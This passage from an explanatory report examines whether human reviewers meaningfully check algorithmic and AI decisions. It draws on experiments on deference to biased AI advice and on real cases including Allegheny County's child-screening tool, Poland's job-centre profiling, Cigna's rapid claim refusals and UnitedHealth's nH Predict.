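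Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest that this matters. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said they lacked feedback on the quality of their own and the AI's decisions. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes help explain why a fair-minded person might approve an unfair output.

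### Choosing among equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), people followed an AI's bias much more closely. The researchers analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. All candidates were men, and their names and student societies indicated their race.

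The researchers had used ratings from an earlier panel to select four work histories of similar quality for each job. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, with no good reason to prefer either group. The table shows the estimated probability that White candidates were in the majority.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
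|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on simulations with three real language models, and people reproduced it almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time and people did so 75% of the time. A few of the comparisons of moderately biased advice with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant. People resisted the severe bias slightly, but it still determined most of their choices.

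Even people who rated the system's recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as White men in high-status jobs, but by 49 points when it went against one. These participants may have been watching for the prejudices they already knew about.

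The experiment may exaggerate the AI's influence, because a recruiter who has to leave out one of four equally good candidates might sensibly use a recommendation as a tie-breaker. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would choose a weak candidate over a strong one on the AI's advice. But tie-breaking can still do harm. A manager who checked the shortlists one at a time would find no mistakes, even if 90% of them favoured the same race.

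Ethical decisions may often resemble this experiment more than the European one. The charity's officer could find the claims of households A and B almost equally strong, and a recommendation probably influences her most when she has little reason of her own to prefer either.

Liu and Moore's *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict about moral wrongdoing depended on whether it fitted their prior beliefs, and on their general attitude to AI. A reviewer is therefore less likely to catch an unfair output when she shares the prejudice behind it.

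### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

Researchers can give people opposite advice about a dilemma that has no agreed answer, since they cannot build a known error into it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) did this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked 1,269 people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger.

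Before answering, each person read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw an argument for it. ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022, but the researchers told some people it came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people then thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
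|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

People received the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. The last column therefore estimates the minimum share of people who would have answered differently if they had read the opposite advice. This share is more than two in five in every row. Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference.

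Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any recommendation as a way out of a painful choice, then persuade themselves that it was sound. Among those who followed the advice, people who attributed it to ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than people who attributed it to the moral advisor, but they found the same advice more plausible. When the advice included an argument, the ChatGPT group rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.79 in the other group. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who doubted ChatGPT's authority may have followed its advice only if they found it especially convincing.

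The effect may also look larger than it was, because the analysis left out anyone who could not later identify both the adviser and the advice. The study had no group without advice, so it is hard to tell which recommendation influenced people more. In earlier research, most people thought it wrong to push the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had most of the effect. Wolff found the opposite pattern in doctoral research on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule changed people's choices, but advice to seek the best overall outcome had little effect. Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar influence.

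### An AI in place of the crowd

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted his method to moral dilemmas in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a study of 165 people in Russia. One group joined a video call with six people secretly working for the researchers. In 12 of 18 dilemmas, these six gave scripted answers that went against common moral views. Other participants heard the scripted answers from an "AI" that was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. The answers came either on their own or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without any influence.

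On the study's index, where a lower number means more conformity, people averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. Giving reasons made the AI significantly more influential, and its influence then did not differ significantly from the human majority's.

This doesn't establish that the majority and the reasoning AI were equally powerful. Each group had only about 40 people, and the difference of 0.11 between these two had a standard error of 0.15, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as the one between the two AI groups. The index is also hard to interpret because its reference answers, according to Venerina and colleagues, came from the control group, whose views the scripted answers were meant to contradict.

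Participants answered aloud and then wrote their answer on an individual form. When they faced a human majority, 56% of their spoken answers differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6% when they faced the AI that gave reasons. People often agreed with the human group only in public. Venerina and colleagues infer that the reasoning AI had changed people's minds and that the change might last. However, people have less reason to hide their opinions from a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" The researchers also did not ask the same questions again a week later to see whether the change had lasted.

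Reasons mattered here but not in the ChatGPT experiment, possibly because people in Russia heard the AI give one strange answer after another. When it gave no reasons, it seemed broken, and several participants said in interviews that it needed more training. People in the ChatGPT experiment read only one piece of advice, so they had no earlier strange answers to make them suspicious.

Changes of mind can also be brief. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose one of five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the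 human.

Next, the adviser recommended protecting civilians, even though more people would die in total. Of the 30 cadets who had already changed their answer, 28 changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer and 14 with a different one. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of these changes may have come from asking the same question three times.

### When being influenced is a failure

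Wilson and colleagues could treat a shift towards the AI as a failure, because the candidates were equally good and race gave no reason to choose between them. In the dilemma experiments, a shift shows only that the advice had influence, since a reviewer who is doing her job well will also change her mind after reading a good argument. The absence of a shift doesn't show that she reviewed well either, because a reviewer who never changes her mind may just be stubborn.

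The ChatGPT results are still worrying, because people moved toward whichever answer was recommended, and the advice worked just as well without an argument. If there is a right answer about the stranger on the bridge, people whose answer depended on the advice would have been wrong after one of the two recommendations.

A reviewer's approval is therefore very weak evidence that the AI was right. Suppose an AI gives the right advice on this dilemma 90% of the time, and people respond as they did to ChatGPT's advice when it came with an argument. If pushing is wrong, they will accept right advice 73% of the time and wrong advice 70% of the time, so a person's approval would raise the probability that the advice was right from 90% to 90.4%. If pushing is right, they will accept right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 73% of the time, so approval would lower the probability to 89.6%.

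The charity would face the same problem if its officer saw the software's ranking of A and B before forming her own view. Her signature might then look like an independent judgement when she had mostly adopted the software's ranking.

### Feeling responsible for the result

A reviewer can also be accountable for a decision, and that accountability may be valuable even if she seldom improves the decision. *Don't blame me* tested how software affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone in ten emergencies and had seven seconds to pick an action in each. The screen always showed six actions, but for some people an AI had disabled two, four or five of them as unsafe. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash.

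People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing could not save the drone.

The restrictions improved accuracy only when they left a single action, so people felt least responsible with the safest version of the drone. The researchers also warn that a designer might add a pointless second option to make the overseer feel involved. The overseer might then accept blame for an outcome she had no real chance to prevent.

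An AI may weaken people's sense of responsibility even when they can still choose. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. According to the version published in 2025, the cadets' explicit sense of responsibility fell when they interacted with either of two AIs. Both studies measured how responsible people felt, and people can feel innocent of things that others would rightly blame them for.

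### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation could try to protect a reviewer's independence by asking for her judgement before showing her the AI's output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three crimes and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The statements pointed towards guilt or innocence, which gave the researchers a reference answer. A fictitious AI also rated the defendants, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. About half the participants gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the others gave theirs afterwards.

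| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging before seeing the AI's output helped people a great deal until they saw the AI's mistake. After that, they did not do significantly better than people who had seen the output first.

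Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI's mistake, while 32 gave the answer that the statements supported. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The mistake therefore harmed people's judgements mainly by making them unsure about a case that many of them had already judged correctly.

A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. People who judged first were again more accurate before they saw the AI's error. But after they saw its ratings, only 31% of them got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the people who had seen the ratings first.

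Earlier work was more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Accuracy was highest among people who predicted both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study of food choices by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to follow its errors, though they still followed some.

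For value-laden outputs, judging first has another advantage that does not depend on accuracy. If the officer records her order for households A and B before she sees the software's, the charity can count how often she changes her mind, and in which direction, without a reference answer. A manager could then ask why she switched in a particular case, or send the cases where she and the software first disagreed to someone else. Agudo and colleagues propose, but did not test, a similar arrangement in which a person decides, an AI gives a second opinion, and an independent person or committee examines any disagreement.

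### Bias tests, explanations and training

Many employers include an *implicit association test* in training on unconscious bias. It measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, such as White and high status, to detect associations they may not be aware of. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take the test before choosing candidates and others afterwards.

Those who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. They were also about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status jobs. Overall, task order had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

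The researchers did not report that taking the test first changed how strongly people followed the AI, so the test may have made their choices less stereotypical but no more independent. People's test scores did not help predict their choices. If the test works, reminding people about stereotypes may be enough.

Explanations have had mixed effects on reviewers. The professionals in the European study could see that the generic system gave points for being male, yet they followed it as much as others followed the fair one. Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument to advice did not make it more influential, while Venerina and colleagues found that reasons made an AI more persuasive when its answers went against common moral views. An explanation can help a reviewer find a factual mistake, such as a wrong income, but on a question of value it may work more as one-sided persuasion.

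Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side. The cadets in their experiment received opposing recommendations one after the other and mostly followed the latest one, which gives the idea some support. But no cadet saw both recommendations together, and a balanced display might leave people undecided.

Using a fairer system worked better than warning people about an unfair one. In the European study, it removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

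Other proposals are further from being tested. Gaudeul and colleagues want clear rules on when to override an AI, training for overseers, and regular checks on whether overrides are biased. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals interviewed asked for guidance and feedback, which gives these ideas some support. None of the experiments compared companies that had such rules with companies that did not, so it is unclear whether better company norms would change what reviewers do.

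Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people how chatbots work and helping them develop firmer moral convictions, but they did not test either approach. Familiarity alone may not be enough, since neither experience of hiring nor knowledge of AI in hiring helped predict people's choices in Wilson and colleagues' study. Firm convictions could make a reviewer worse at her job if they stopped her from listening to a good objection.

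### Would professionals take more care?

People may take less care over an invented case than over a real one. Someone who earns $1.25 for a five-minute survey about a runaway trolley has little reason to think hard. In the European study, an applicant who won an imaginary job received about €4.30. A real recruiter knows that her decision could change someone's life, and she might have to defend it to a colleague or a court.

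If two applicants seem equal, she can also phone them, ask for a reference or consult a colleague, which these experiments did not allow. The experiments mostly measured what people decide from information on a screen, so they may underestimate reviewers who have time to investigate.

Professional experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. The European study recruited people from the relevant professions, and more than half of them often used decision-support software at work. The generic system's bias still affected their choices. Nearly half of the cadets changed their answer after one recommendation, although they had spent three months in realistic military exercises with their adviser. Agudo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved similarly when using automated systems in the justice field.

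Real jobs can also make it harder for reviewers to judge independently. The participants in these experiments could disagree with the AI without annoying a manager or missing a target, and most had only a few cases to judge. An employee with a long queue may have to justify every override but not have to justify approvals. Agudo and colleagues note that their laboratory participants accepted the AI's errors much less readily than they would have expected from the high rates of agreement in some systems already in use.

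## Records of review in systems already in use

Researchers, journalists and courts have obtained records of how reviewers handled real cases, including calls about child abuse, profiles of unemployed people and health insurance claims.

### What an override rate can mean

An organisation can record how long a reviewer spends on each case, how often she overrides the system, how often appeals reverse her decisions, and whether outcomes differ between groups. None of these figures shows whether an override was morally better than the output it replaced. The figures are easy to misread even on factual questions, since an override rate of 2% could mean that the system is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve almost anything.

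In an invented example, two offices use software to calculate people's incomes, and a reviewer checks every result.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incomes the software got wrong | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong incomes that the reviewer overrode | 18 | 18 |
| Right incomes that the reviewer overrode | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors among the approved incomes | 2 of 980 (0.2%) | 182 of 980 (18.6%) |

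In both offices, 18 of the 20 overrides were justified. A manager who examined only the overrides would rate the two reviewers equally, although the reviewer in office A catches 90% of the errors and the one in office B catches 9%. She could tell the offices apart by asking someone else to recalculate a random sample of the approved incomes without seeing the software's figures. A sample of 300 would contain about 56 errors in office B, and probably one or none in office A.

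The manager cannot count errors this way when the outputs rest on value judgements, but she can find out whether the reviewer is deciding independently. Suppose the charity's software hides its order for a random selection of household pairs. If the officer chooses differently from the software in 25% of the hidden pairs, but overrides only 2% of the pairs whose order she can see, then seeing the order changes her decision in roughly 23% of cases. If she differs in 2% of both, she agrees with the software, though the test doesn't show whether she should.

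Any two of the three annotators of everyday moral dilemmas agreed on only about two-thirds of the cases, which offers a rough comparison. A reviewer who agreed with software on 99% of such dilemmas might be reaching the same judgements independently, but she is more likely to be deferring to the software.

The time spent on a case can show that a review was too quick to be careful, since nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds. It cannot prove that a longer review was careful, because a reviewer who has the file open for ten minutes may be doing something else.

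### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

When someone reports possible child neglect or abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The decision is partly a value judgement, because an investigation may protect a child but can also be traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong.

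A software fault then created a test that researchers could not ethically have planned. Some database queries returned zeros for information that the county held, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done up to December 2017.

The workers noticed many of the cases in which the score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Later visits support their judgement. Among the families investigated in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

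The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They dismissed 34% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. Only the gap between these figures gives any evidence that the workers could tell which marks were wrong, although the 34% override rate alone might suggest that they reviewed cases independently.

Screeners took the tool into account. They screened in 58% of cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

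De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could hear the call and had access to the original records and time to read them. The workers had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, so workers who trained with it might do worse. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The researchers could not vary the working conditions to see which mattered.

A recalculated score is a good guide to what the tool should have predicted, but not to whether the county should have investigated the family. The study is therefore good evidence that people can make up for missing facts, but weaker evidence that they can correct a bad value judgement. The county has since fixed the fault and replaced this first version of the tool.

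### Racial gaps in investigations

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and other researchers compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They repeated the analysis after the county sent them better data, and published the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of reported children who were, or would have been, screened in. The last row comes from the researchers' counts of children in each risk category.

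| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, if it screened in every high-risk child | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, if it screened in only the mandatory cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the tool's racial disparity. The first two rows suggest only that the workers roughly kept their existing gap instead of adopting the tool's larger one. This was still valuable if the larger gap was unfair. The comparison depends on the cut-off the tool would have used alone, but the tool's gap is wider than the workers' at both cut-offs in the table.

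A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Workers were right to discount some high scores if Black families appear in public records more often because agencies have watched them more closely. But if the scores reflected real danger, some Black children may have gone without protection they needed. Better data could help establish which explanation is right, but people would still have to decide how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable to prevent one case of abuse.

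The researchers' findings on accuracy were much less stable. In their original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and the researchers no longer think either was clearly more accurate. Both analyses measured accuracy against outcomes that the tool was built to predict but the workers were not trying to predict. The workers' decisions could also affect those outcomes, since a child is less likely to be removed from home if nobody investigates.

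*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, offers better evidence about cause and effect because it compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, possibly because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Here the tool seems to have restrained people, the reverse of what seems to have happened in Allegheny. The workers in the experiment said they wanted greater equality, so the score might have less effect on people who do not.

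### Profiles that Polish clerks rarely changed

Polish job centres used an automated system from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help an unemployed person could apply for. According to GISWatch, it combined demographic information with answers from an interview, gave each item 0 to 8 points, and assigned the person to one of three profiles. A clerk conducted the interview on a computer. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin notes that the question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open but had 22 preset answers.

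The system put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III were less likely to get help, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be in that group. Someone who thinks job centres should help the people most likely to find work could defend this, but anyone who would put those who struggle most first would want nearly the reverse.

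Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in only 0.58% of cases. Its explanations included clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors, and their belief that the computer was objective.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. An override rate below 1% in offices that mostly wanted the system changed is a strong sign that review was nominal, although a clerk could dislike the system and still agree with most of the profiles it assigned.

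The official override rate may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the computer. Clerks entered the answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile for the person in front of her could choose a different preset answer instead of overriding the result. This would help the person, but her managers would see the case recorded as agreement.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in law which data the system could use. The tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government scrapped the system the following year. Clerks had approved thousands of individual profiles, but the decisive objection was about who had the authority to set the rules.

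### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to check some claims against a list of the conditions for which it will pay for each test or treatment. If the condition doesn't match the test or treatment, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

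One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that refusing 50 claims took ten seconds and said, "We literally click and submit".

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests, that doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A list of permitted combinations is simpler than most AI, but it raises the same worry that human review may be nominal.

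Before PxDx, a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to examine it. With the list, Cigna could refuse these claims at little cost. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience", but added the test. Its officials made the value judgement when they weighed savings against patients' bills, and the doctors who later signed the refusals had little chance to reconsider it.

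An appeal corrected at least one refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal another company doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

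Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal. If 5% of 300,000 people appealed and 80% of them won (an invented figure), the company would reverse 12,000 refusals. The true share of wrong refusals could be as low as 4% if none of the people who did not appeal had a good claim, or as high as 99% if all of them did. Narrowing that range would require evidence about the people who did not appeal.

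Patients have sued Cigna in California over PxDx. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal court found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through the system, and it let part of the case continue. Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the plaintiffs planned to ask by 29 October to represent a wider class of patients. The court has not decided whether the reviews were lawful.

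### UnitedHealth and the length of a rehabilitation stay

A similar lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US seller of private Medicare plans, shows how hard it can be to find out what reviewers did. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage too early.

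UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a more careful process, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who examine each patient's clinical information and apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Letting junior staff approve but not refuse care is a sensible safeguard, much like Nowak's rule for aid software.

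Even on this account, the tool can affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay, although UnitedHealth Group says the coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. If each review had a 10% chance of ending coverage, a patient scheduled for three reviews would have about a 27% chance of losing it, even if the doctor never saw a prediction.

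The coordinators may also have had little freedom to disagree with the model. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If these claims are true, a low override rate would mostly measure staff obedience. UnitedHealth denies the plaintiffs' allegations.

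A US Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how much the tool contributed, because the company introduced a new care manager at the same time.

In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose and oversight of the nH Predict tool, and about the evaluation and pay of the staff who used it, some dating back to 2017. The court left open whether the tool decides coverage. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise that clinical staff and doctors would make those decisions.

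The case was still at an early stage in the autumn. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, notes that the court had not certified a class, and the *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The most useful records would show how many cases each doctor reviewed, how long each review took, and how often patients stayed longer than predicted because a doctor or coordinator thought they should.

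### Yellow cases at the bank

Banks often reserve human judgement for cases that their rules do not settle. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval and red means rejection. Yellow cases go to risk analysts, who examine the applicant's finances and make the final decision. Most such systems use fixed if-then rules, not AI that learns from data.

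One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser would not have expected the bank to be able to lend to them, but a colleague found their situation understandable and said to process the application by hand. Their income had dropped only temporarily, while they looked after a baby, but the bank still had to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give people in that position.

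This case depended on an adviser who met the customers and a colleague willing to depart from the standard process. Front-desk staff have no power to decide when the signal is clear, so a similar couple with a red light and a less persistent adviser might be rejected, and an override rate for yellow cases would not include them.

HIIG also found that discretion could allow employees' prejudices about people's circumstances to impair their assessments. Some employees did not know whether their bank's system used AI or fixed rules, which makes it harder to judge when to distrust it. The evidence comes from interviews and includes no count of overrides, so it shows where employees use judgement but not whether that judgement makes lending fairer overall.

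### Reversals by Meta's Oversight Board

A dispute like the one over "The Terror of War" can now go to the Oversight Board, a body outside Meta that can overrule the company on individual posts. According to its first annual report, the Board overturned Meta in 14 of its 20 decisions up to the end of 2021. The Board had received more than a million appeals and chose cases that were difficult or important, so this 70% is not Meta's error rate for all posts, or even for appealed posts. If Meta had been wrong in only 5% of a million appeals, the Board would still have had 50,000 wrong decisions to choose from.

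According to the same report, Meta reversed its decision in 51 of 130 cases after the Board shortlisted them. Many of these decisions were probably plain mistakes, since Meta reversed them without waiting for a ruling. The remaining cases were more likely to involve a real dispute about values. Where the Board overturned Meta's decision in those cases, its ruling explains why it disagreed, but a different board might have reached a different answer.

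### What the reviewers had

| Reviewers | Information beyond the output | Time | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the original records | Enough to read the records | Yes, with approval for the highest scores |
| Polish clerks | An interview with the person | Little | Formal, but some feared their supervisors |
| Cigna doctors | None, according to former staff | 1.2 seconds on average | Unclear |
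| UnitedHealth doctors | Clinical information, according to the company | Not public | Disputed |
| Bank risk analysts | Detailed finances and personal circumstances | Not reported | Yes, in yellow cases |
| Oversight Board members | Outside advice and public comments | Often weeks or months | Yes, and Meta must comply for the post |

The Polish clerks met the people they were profiling, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why they changed so few profiles. They also needed time to use what they had learned and confidence that a supervisor would accept their decision. The Oversight Board has both, but it decided only 20 cases in its first 15 months. One Cigna doctor signed 121,000 refusals in two months, and no insurer could review every vitamin D test as closely as the Board reviews its cases.

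Money may also matter, since every refusal saved Cigna the price of a test. Allegheny's call workers had less reason to favour one answer, because the county investigated about as many families as its staff could handle, and overriding the tool did not save or cost it much.

Allegheny also looks better partly because a software fault happened to test its workers. Nobody has published a comparable test of the clerks in Poland or the doctors at Cigna and UnitedHealth, and some of them may have caught errors that the records don't show. These organisations differed in too many ways to show whether information, time or authority mattered most. An insurer could test the effect of time by giving a random half of its doctors fewer cases a day, then asking outside doctors to re-examine a sample of both groups' refusals.

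## Ratings and surveys: could an AI do the ethical checking?

Cigna's doctors had far more claims than they could properly review, but an AI model could have read them all. Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton business school professor, predicts in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that AI ethics checkers may become as common as spellcheckers. Such a checker would read each output from another system and look for moral problems. Much of the evidence on this idea comes from ratings of AI moral reasoning and surveys of where people would accept it.

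### The case for a second AI

A checker can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs raise a serious ethical question, and a reviewer has time to read 500. If she picks them at random, she will see about five of the serious ones. If an AI model picks them and 430 of its choices are false alarms, she will still see 70.

Some models have been inconsistent in their ethical judgements, even though they don't get tired at the end of a shift. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two dilemmas to two OpenAI models from 2024, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise avoided or refused to give a clear answer. Two requests picked at random would have received the same type of response only about a third of the time. The other model, o1-mini, said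 yes to the lever 99.2% of the time. When the question was about pushing a man off a bridge, GPT-4o was fairly consistent but o1-mini was not.

Newer models tend to answer a repeated question more consistently, but rewording it may still change their answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could shift when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Maier, a researcher, told PsyPost that models in one study also had a systematic yes–no bias that people lacked. A charity could test for this by asking its checker both "Is this refusal acceptable?" and "Is this refusal unacceptable?", then send the file to an officer if the answers conflict.

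Supporters can also point out that a model gets no bonus for approving a profitable output, but whoever chooses the checker's model, instructions and threshold can build their own interests into it. Cigna's officials, for example, had the savings in mind when they decided which tests to put on the company's list of permitted tests.

### People often prefer the AI's reasoning

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 US adults to compare ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a university student wrote the other. The researchers used the best of the students' answers and did not at first tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages.

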